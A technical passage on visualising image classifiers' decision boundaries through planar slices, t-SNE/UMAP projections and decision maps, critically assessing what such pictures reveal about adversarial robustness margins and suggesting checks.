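Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used planes of the first kind to draw the boundary before and after adversarial fine-tuning. Their pictures show the distance to the boundary well, but the straighter boundaries after fine-tuning are evidence only about average curvature.

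### The usual choices of plane

The table gives the distance that each kind of plane would show if a flat boundary lay 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image.

| Plane | Distance shown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two random directions | Typically 4, mostly between 2 and 17 | Misses nearby boundaries |
| Loss gradient and a random direction | About 0.1 divided by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and N | Misleads if the gradient points the wrong way |
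| Shortest perturbation and a random direction | 0.1 | Shows only typical bending |
| Two perpendicular adversarial directions | 0.1 if N lies in the plane | Depends on the quality of the attack |
| Three images | Depends on the images | Usually too coarse to show a margin |

A plane containing two adversarial directions can reveal that an attack missed the nearest boundary point. In an earlier example, an attack returned two perpendicular directions that each reached the same flat boundary at a distance of 0.141. In the slice through both directions, the boundary is a straight line that crosses each axis at 0.141, and its closest point to the image, midway between the axes, is only 0.10 away.

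Work by Yue and colleagues shows that gradients can be a poor guide for choosing the plane. They put a fixed filter, modelled on the electrical connections between cells in the retina, in front of a ResNet-50 that classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The combined model had 47.5% accuracy under PGD. The first direction for their slices was the loss gradient averaged over ten noisy copies of the image, and the second was the part of the original gradient perpendicular to the first. One passage in the paper calls the second direction random, but the method section derives it from the gradient. The combined model's slices showed a closed, roughly circular region of correct predictions around the image. Slices of the undefended network and three other defences had no such region.

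The gradients for both the attack and the slices had skipped the filter. When Yue and colleagues let gradients pass through it, their attacks succeeded and the closed region no longer appeared. The filter has no trainable weights, so this change can't have moved the boundary. The earlier slices probably followed directions that missed the nearest parts of the boundary. Yue and colleagues had measured the region's shape on all test images, so looking at more images would not have revealed the problem.

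### Comparing two networks

Suppose two networks have flat boundaries at the same distance from an image, and someone draws each on its own random plane. In 40% of cases, one boundary will look at least twice as far away as the other. If one boundary is actually twice as far away as the other, the farther one will look closer in 20% of cases.

Drawing both networks' boundaries on the same random plane helps only if the boundaries face in similar directions. If those directions are unrelated, the distortion still varies independently for each network.

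Choosing the plane for one of the networks biases the comparison more seriously. Suppose both networks have a margin of 0.1, and the cosine of the angle between the perpendiculars to their boundaries is 0.1. On a plane that contains the first network's perpendicular and a random direction, the first boundary appears at a distance of 0.1 and the second at about 1, so the second network looks ten times as robust although its margin is the same. This could easily happen if someone drew a defended network on a plane built from the undefended network's adversarial examples.

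### Planes through three images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used slices to study whether training the same kind of network twice produces the same class regions. They take three images x₁, x₂ and x₃, use x₂ − x₁ as the first direction and the perpendicular part of x₃ − x₁ as the second, and extend the picture slightly beyond the images. (Their printed formula multiplies the first direction by its own squared length. Without a division by that squared length, the picture would run far past the second image.)

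Somepalli and colleagues chose such planes because slices far from any real image had little structure. In their supplement, on planes through images of random pixels, a DenseNet predicted bird everywhere and a vision transformer predicted frog or automobile.

They also prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough with its input gives nearly the same output over most of input space. But the proof uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole space. If the probability of the correct class falls from nearly 1 to one half within 0.1 of even one CIFAR-10 image, that constant is so large that the theorem's probability bound becomes negative. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why slices of ordinary networks look uniform, and the pictures are better evidence of that uniformity.

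To compare two networks, Somepalli and colleagues took 500 planes, classified 2,500 points on each, and counted how often the networks agreed. The table gives the average agreement between networks of the same kind trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights.

| Architecture | Agreement on the planes | Agreement on test images |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 30 times the usual width | 86.6% | 96.2% |
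| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 96.0% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 86.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.6% |

They conclude that retraining a network reproduces its class regions quite closely, especially for wide convolutional networks. Different convolutional architectures also gave similar regions, but fully connected networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers differed from them and from one another. Some of these differences may reflect accuracy, since the small vision transformer had 75.5% test accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the ResNet-18. However, the MLP-Mixer was less reproducible than the transformer despite being more accurate.

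Somepalli and colleagues also counted the separate class regions on each of 1,000 planes, for ResNet-18s of different widths. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the count peaked at the width where the network was just large enough to fit most of the training images. Agreement between training runs fell at about the same width. Wider networks had fewer, smoother regions, so fitting the wrong labels did not require so many regions.

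These results give a baseline for studying a defence. Two undefended ResNet-18s from separate training runs disagree on about 16% of the points, so if a defended and an undefended network disagree on 18%, they may differ little more than two undefended networks do.

However, a high score is weak evidence about margins. If the colour values of two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.25 on average, the images are at least 13.9 apart in ℓ2. With 2,500 points on the plane, neighbouring points in the direction from one image to the other are at least 0.34 apart, which is more than most margins in a naturally trained network. Two networks could therefore agree at every grid point even if one had a boundary just beside each image and the other did not.

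### Planes through the farthest boundary point

Paiton and colleagues chose their planes to challenge their conclusion that the boundary stays close to an image throughout large subspaces. From the subspaces they had already sampled around each image, they took the one with the largest distance coefficient, which is high when the boundary is farther from the image between the axes than along them.

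The horizontal axis is the adversarial direction with the largest distance in that subspace. The vertical axis is the perpendicular component of the vector from the image to the farthest sampled boundary point. The plane therefore contains the image, one of its adversarial examples and that boundary point. An arrow marks the boundary point, and shading marks invalid pixel values.

The slices show a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network around randomly chosen test images, and include both smooth boundaries and rarer ones that recede between the axes. Because the rule selects the worst sampled case for each image, the smooth slices are fairly strong evidence that the boundary stays close around those images.

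Under the same rule, the plane usually leaves out the direction to the nearest boundary point, so these pictures are unsuitable for measuring a margin. They also can't show the effect of adversarial training, because they cover only the naturally trained network. The distance coefficients cover both networks and were consistently smaller after adversarial training, so the distance to the boundary varied less from axis to axis, relative to the distance itself.

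Paiton and colleagues show one slice of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's boundary, on the plane containing a picture of a dog and two adversarial directions. The boundary curves around the image on this plane. But its principal curvatures had mixed signs at every point they examined, so a different plane through the same point could show it curving away from the image.

On MNIST, most of the adversarial examples lay in thin strips between the class boundary and the edge of the valid range. If the invalid region were not shaded, a reader would think an attacker could use large areas of another class, when only a small part of them is valid.

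### Exact slices with SplineCam

A grid can miss a narrow fold, such as the ones that catastrophic overfitting produces. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, avoid the grid for networks of rectified linear units and other piecewise linear functions. Their program computes the boundary on a chosen plane exactly, up to rounding error:

1. Start with a polygon on the plane. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which crosses the plane in a straight line. These lines divide the polygon into smaller regions.
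2. Within each region, the first layer is a linear function plus a constant. The units in the second layer therefore also switch along straight lines there, and these lines divide the region further.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. In each final region, the difference F between two logits is linear plus a constant, so the boundary F = 0 is a straight segment or is absent.

For example, let F = x₂ − max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁). Both units switch at the line x₁ = 0. F is x₂ − x₁ to the right of this line and x₂ + x₁ to the left, so the boundary is a V with its corner at the origin.

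The computation can be slow because n lines can divide a polygon into on the order of n² regions. For a small convolutional network that distinguishes two breeds of cat, three slices of 60,000 to 120,000 regions each took 5 to 14 minutes. VGG16, a network with 138 million weights, took about 7 minutes for only 1,000 regions. For a smaller network of the same family, the time grew roughly in proportion to the area of the slice.

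SplineCam can't draw an exact slice of a network with smooth activation functions, such as those Paiton and colleagues used to measure curvature, because these functions have no linear regions. Max pooling is piecewise linear, but Humayun and colleagues replaced it with average pooling or strided convolutions in their VGG networks for simplicity. A picture of the altered network doesn't show the original network's boundary.

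Even an exact drawing shows the boundary only in the chosen plane. In one series of slices, the boundary between the two breeds of cat moved outside the plotted area between epochs 100 and 150 of training. It had moved away from the images within that plane, but it could have stayed just as close to them in other directions.

Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice may be enough to describe the linear regions near an image. They drew 20 random planes through each of five training images. The standard deviation of the average region size between planes was less than a tenth of the standard deviation of region sizes within a plane. This is weak evidence, because an average over many regions varies less than single regions do. The comparison also concerns the lines where units switch, most of which are not class boundaries. The distance from an image to a flat class boundary, measured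 within the plane, can easily differ several-fold between random planes.

### Checking what a slice shows

The planes for both networks should be chosen by the same rule. For example, each plane can be defined by the shortest perturbation that a fixed set of attacks finds for that network and a random direction generated from the same seed. This usually gives each network a different plane. To show whether a defence moved the boundary along one particular direction, both networks should also be drawn on the same plane. Drawing each network on its own plane and on the other's allows both comparisons with four pictures.

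A circle centered on the image, with a radius equal to the shortest distance that any attack found, shows the measured margin on the plot. On a plane that contains the corresponding adversarial example, the boundary should touch the circle. If it enters the circle at a valid image, the attacks missed a closer point, and the measured margin is too large. On other planes, the gap between the circle and the boundary shows how much of the apparent safety comes from the choice of plane. For an ℓ∞ margin ε, the circle becomes the polygon of points where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

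The images should be a random sample, chosen before anyone sees the slices. If a pattern appears in all of 10 images, its true frequency could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. If it appears in all of 100 images, the lower limit rises to 97%.

Counting also requires a definition that a program can apply, such as the number of separate class regions within a fixed distance of the image, or whether the region around the image is closed. Researchers should repeat the count with several random second directions for each image, and on a finer grid. If halving the grid spacing changes the number of regions, the original grid was too coarse to count them.

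## Drawing the boundary on a projection of the data

A projection places every image in the dataset on a plane, usually as a dot coloured by class, whereas a slice shows one plane through input space and leaves out nearly all of the dataset. Papers on defences often include projection plots. The width of the empty space between two groups of dots depends heavily on the projection method, even though the space looks like a margin, and the dots don't show where the network changes its prediction.

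### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Each pixel of a slice represents exactly one input, but a projection can put distant inputs at the same spot, just as the front and back of a globe overlap when it is flattened onto a disc. In a linear two-dimensional projection of CIFAR-10 images, a 3,070-dimensional set of inputs shares each position, and the network may predict several classes within that set. A pixel where no data point lands therefore doesn't correspond to any particular input, so it has no predicted class of its own.

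Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. This projection can shorten distances but not lengthen them, and the dropped directions may be the ones an attacker uses. In the two-feature example, the first principal component lies within 3° of the first feature and accounts for 99.6% of the variance. The class mean is 0.125 from the boundary, but moving it to the nearest boundary point shifts it by only 0.009 along this component. The classes also overlap so much along this component that the best threshold is only 84% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the classifier using both features.

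t-SNE tries to keep near neighbours together and largely ignores longer distances. For each point i, it turns the distance dᵢⱼ to every other point j into a probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

t-SNE sets the width σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves the dots until similarities computed from their distances in the plot match these probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP also tries to preserve which points are neighbours, but it measures closeness and optimises the plot differently.

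### How a slight difference becomes a wide gap

Two kinds of change in the data leave the t-SNE probabilities the same. Multiplying every distance by 10 also multiplies every σᵢ by 10, which cancels the change, so the plot doesn't show the scale of the original distances. Adding the same constant to every squared distance has no effect either, because the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor.

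Suppose two groups of points have distances of 1 within each group and 5 between them. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance makes these distances 100.005 and 100.125. Points in different groups are now only 0.12% farther apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE draws the same picture if it starts from the same initial positions. Giving each point its own extra coordinate, set to 70.7 for that point and zero for all the others, produces such data. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly the same effect.

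UMAP has a similar weakness because it first subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) describes a version that uses squared distances, so an added constant cancels exactly. A clear gap in either kind of plot is therefore evidence that the groups differ, but not that they are far apart.

### From scattered dots to a decision map

A decision map fills the empty pixels by inventing an input for each one. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, describe the usual procedure:

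1. Train the classifier.
2. Project a set of images onto the plane.
3. Learn an inverse projection, a function that takes a position on the plane and returns an input. For the position of a known image, it should return something close to that image.
4. Lay a regular grid of pixels over the plot and apply the inverse projection to each pixel.
5. Classify the reconstructed inputs and colour each pixel by the predicted class.

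The boundary on the map is the line where the colour changes. Its position depends on the projection and the inverse projection as well as on the classifier.

In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (2019), Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues tested how much the projection matters. They trained four kinds of classifier to tell T-shirts from ankle boots, which all four did almost perfectly, and drew each classifier with 28 projections. They expected two compact regions with a smooth border. Some projections, including t-SNE and UMAP, came close, while others gave jagged borders or scattered regions for the same classifier. The test favours projections that make boundaries look simple, but these could also hide real complexity.

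On a harder task with ten classes, the maps contained many small islands of one colour inside another. An island can be a real pocket of another class or a projection error. Rodrigues and colleagues reduced the number of islands by removing the 15 to 20% of images whose nearest neighbours changed most in the projection. Filtering makes a map easier to read, but someone looking for the small folds that adversarial training can produce should also inspect the unfiltered map.

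### Three kinds of map and some added views

The 2023 comparison covered three methods:

| Method | How it places the images | How it reconstructs an input | Does the layout depend on the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary maps (DBM) | Any projection, here UMAP | A separate neural network learns to undo the projection | No |
| Supervised maps (SDBM) | A network compresses each image to two numbers, with an extra loss for predicting its class | The second half of the same network | No, if trained with the true labels |
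| DeepView | UMAP, with distances that include changes in the classifier's output | Weighted averages of learned reference points | Yes |

DeepView measures the distance between two images by adding up changes along the straight line that joins them. In the published experiments, changes in the classifier's probabilities had a weight of 35% and ordinary distance had a weight of 65%. Schulz and colleagues applied DeepView to a ResNet-20 and 300 CIFAR-10 test images. A nearest-neighbour rule on the UMAP plot recovered the network's predictions for 96.3% of images with DeepView's distances, compared with 18.3% with ordinary distances. However, DeepView uses the network's outputs to arrange the images, so clear groups on its maps are not independent evidence that the network separates the classes well.

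No method was best throughout in the comparison by Wang, Machado and Telea. They used four real datasets and, among other scores, measured how often a data point landed on a pixel of the correct colour. DBM did best on MNIST, SDBM on Fashion MNIST and DeepView on Reuters news articles. DBM failed on the news articles, which had 5,000 features each. SDBM produced the smoothest maps, but its pixels changed class most often when the researchers repeatedly projected and reconstructed them. DeepView was by far the slowest and could not produce maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels.

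*Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2024) adds further pictures of the same area to the basic map. One shows the distance, estimated with DeepFool, from each reconstructed input to the real class boundary. On MNIST, this distance varied in complex ways within single-coloured regions, and some whole regions were close to a boundary although the network was highly confident there. A pixel's distance to the nearest change of colour was a poor guide to the distance to the boundary in input space.

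In an earlier attempt at such a picture, Rodrigues and colleagues used adversarial examples to estimate distances to the decision boundary on Fashion MNIST. The map was almost entirely dark because nearly every input had an adversarial example close by. They preferred a smoother and faster estimate, which searches along the line to the nearest data point of another class, but it usually gives a much looser upper bound on the distance. The dark map is more informative for judging a defence because it shows that the margins were small almost everywhere.

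### The map covers only a surface

Even a map with 250,000 pixels may show only a small part of input space. When Wang, Machado and Telea reconstructed the input for each pixel in three maps of a dataset with only three dimensions, the inputs formed a thin, curved sheet through the data. The maps did not show how the classifier behaves above or below the sheet.

Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, tested whether this also happens in higher dimensions, where the sheet can't be seen directly. They used five datasets of 5,000 points each: three sets of synthetic Gaussian clusters, a set of smartphone motion recordings and MNIST. They estimated the local number of dimensions, called the intrinsic dimension, by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among each point's 120 nearest neighbours. They did this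 before and after projecting and reconstructing the points.

| Dataset | Input dimensions | Original data | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Clusters | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Clusters | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Motion recordings | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| MNIST | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

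The estimate is too low for the 100-dimensional clusters, probably because 120 neighbours are too few, but that hardly affects values near 2. DeepView's values are higher because its surface, though still two-dimensional, is so crumpled that a coarse sample of it seems to have more dimensions. Wang and Telea also reconstructed a grid of 500 by 500 pixels for each map, and DeepView's average was 2.20, with peaks of up to 9 near the data. When they sampled two of the areas with high values more finely, the estimate there fell to about 2.

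The same result follows from calculus for any smooth inverse projection. A small step on the map has two components, so the resulting change in the input is a combination of two directions, the columns of the inverse projection's Jacobian matrix. Wang and Telea note that space-filling curves can map a low-dimensional space onto a higher-dimensional one, so the result need not hold for every method. But such mappings are not smooth, and none of the methods they tested behaves like them.

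A decision map is therefore a slice along a curved surface, and the boundary it shows is the line where that surface meets the real class boundary. If the direction perpendicular to the class boundary were unrelated to the directions of the surface, the boundary would typically look about 39 times as far away as it is, as on a random plane. The surface follows the data, so the true factor may differ. One can estimate it at any pixel from the angle between the perpendicular and the plane spanned by the two columns of the Jacobian.

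### Smooth surfaces and crumpled ones

The shape of the surface can also create false bends in the boundary. In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2025), Wang and Telea extended the study to six inverse projections and compared the maps with the real boundaries of six classifiers on three-dimensional data. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but it looked complex and jagged in the DeepView and iLAMP maps because the surfaces of those two methods were crumpled. The maps also missed real structure, as none of the six showed both of the separate regions that a decision tree assigned to one class.

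In the extension, Wang and Telea also explain why some methods can appear to reach more dimensions. They changed the estimate to count only components with at least 1% of the variance, because many tiny components had inflated the old count for iLAMP. The new numbers are therefore not comparable with those in the table above; the estimate for MNIST itself fell from 53.33 to 20.04. The estimate for iMDS on MNIST was 28.68, but its mean squared reconstruction error was about 619,000, compared with 0.05 or less for DBM and DeepView. Its reconstructed digits looked like noise, and closer analysis of the clusters showed a plane with random scatter around it.

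Wang and Telea recommend smoother surfaces, even though these pass less exactly through the data. Smooth methods that ignore the classifier also help when comparing a network before and after a defence. DBM, for example, can draw both versions of the network on the same surface, so any change in the map comes from the class boundary. DeepView rearranges the images for each version, so a boundary may look different because the surface has moved.

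### Moving the surface, or changing what is projected

Two methods from 2026 respond to these limits. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. Its network describes each image with the two coordinates of the projection and 16 numbers for the information that the projection loses. A second network is trained to predict the coordinates from the 16 numbers, and the first is trained to prevent this, much as a feature extractor is trained against a discriminator in domain-adversarial training. On MNIST with UMAP, a new network trained on the 16 numbers explained only 3% of the variance in the coordinates, compared with 90% without the adversarial training.

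To explore input space, the user picks a place on the map and a target image, then moves a slider that pulls the surface towards the target or pushes it away. The intrinsic dimension was about 2 without this control and about 3 with one target and 50 slider positions combined. Wang and colleagues expect each additional independent target to add about one dimension. The user can search more actively for nearby boundaries this way, but each map still shows one surface, and a few extra directions are a small share of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and colleagues' example of a moving decision map used synthetic three-dimensional data.

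Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, keep a fixed surface but change how they arrange the images. They replace each pixel value with its Shapley value, an estimate of how much that pixel contributed to the network's output, and project these values instead. The inverse projection still returns ordinary images. Map accuracy, the share of images that land on a pixel of the predicted class, changed as follows:

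| Dataset | Projection of pixel values | Projection of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| Four classes of CIFAR-10 | 49.4% | 44.4% |

(The paper's text gives 95.8% for the first MNIST figure.) On SVHN, the improved map showed separate regions for light and dark versions of the digits 3 and 7, and preprocessing those two classes raised the network's accuracy by 1.3%. But the method did not help on the harder CIFAR-10 images, whose reconstructions did not resemble the originals. The first maps of all ten classes were less than 20% accurate. Shapley values also depend on the network, so a defence would change the surface as well as the boundary.

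### A good score does not make a map reliable

Low map accuracy is a good reason to reject a map, because a map that gives most images the wrong colour can't be trusted between them. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the map is reliable. iLAMP has zero reconstruction error on the images used to build the map, yet it drew false bends in flat boundaries. On simple synthetic clusters, DBM, SDBM and DeepView all had perfect scores on the test images, but DeepView's surface had abrupt jumps between the clusters.

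Both cases arise because these scores use only pixels with a known image, while the boundary usually runs through the gaps between them. DeepView's map of CIFAR-10 agreed with the network for 99.5% of the images used to build it and 83.3% of held-out images. The held-out figure better indicates how well the map agrees with the network in the gaps, though the inputs there, unlike held-out images, are not real photographs.

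Scores that measure the projection itself can also miss large distortions. A common score is the share of each point's nearest neighbours that remain its neighbours in the plot. Suppose the data has two groups of 100 points and the score uses the 10 nearest neighbours. If the plot preserves the arrangement within each group, the score is perfect whether the plot shows the groups almost touching or a thousand units apart.

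### What DIAL's t-SNE plots support

Levi and colleagues show t-SNE plots of DIAL's logits for natural and attacked images as evidence that DIAL separates the classes. If most attacked images lie in the group of their correct class, the attack probably failed to change most predictions. The plots are evidence about that attack, but accuracy under the same attack measures its effect more directly.

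The plots can't show the margin in input space, because networks with very different boundaries can give the same logits on the data. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with dogs at −1 and cats at 1. In one network, the cat logit minus the dog logit rises sharply from −5 to 5 at 0, and in another it does so at 0.9. The two networks give the same logits for each image, so their plots are identical, but the cats' margin is 1 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. The plots would still be identical if they included images perturbed by up to 0.05.

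The width of the gaps in DIAL's plot also can't be compared with that in another defence's plot, because t-SNE doesn't preserve scale. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 would leave the plot unchanged, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the logits are farther apart. Having only ten logits leaves less room for the extra coordinates that hid the small difference earlier, but it doesn't solve this scale problem.

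The plot also depends on the attack. AFD was 22 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, so its classes would look better separated in a plot of logits for PGD examples than in one for AutoAttack examples. If natural and attacked images are in separate t-SNE plots, the positions of the points can't show whether the two sets of logits match, because each run arranges its points independently.

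Even without a projection, a histogram of the correct logit minus the highest other logit, for natural and attacked images, would show how many images crossed the boundary and by how much. The distances would be in logits, not pixels.

### Checks to run on a projection or map

1. Compare distances before and after projection. For a sample of pairs, plot the distance on the plane against the distance in the original space. Include each image's closest known adversarial example, since those distances matter most for a margin.
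2. Repeat t-SNE or UMAP with several random seeds and neighbour settings. Then project points drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data. If these also form separate groups, the groups in the original plot are weak evidence.
3. Compute map accuracy on images that played no part in building the projection or its inverse. Use the network's predictions as the correct colours, so that the score measures the map's errors and not the network's.
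4. Draw a linear classifier on the same surface. Its real boundary is flat, so any sharp bends or islands come from the map.
5. Look at the reconstructed inputs on both sides of the boundary, and measure how far they are from the nearest training image. Also compute the size of the Jacobian there. A large value means that neighbouring pixels stand for very different inputs, so the position of the boundary between them is uncertain.
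6. Use one fixed surface for the networks with and without the defence, and repeat the comparison with a different projection. Then measure the margins of the original images with minimum-norm attacks. If the coloured region around an image grows but its measured margin doesn't, the boundary has moved along the surface without moving away from the image in the directions an attacker would use.
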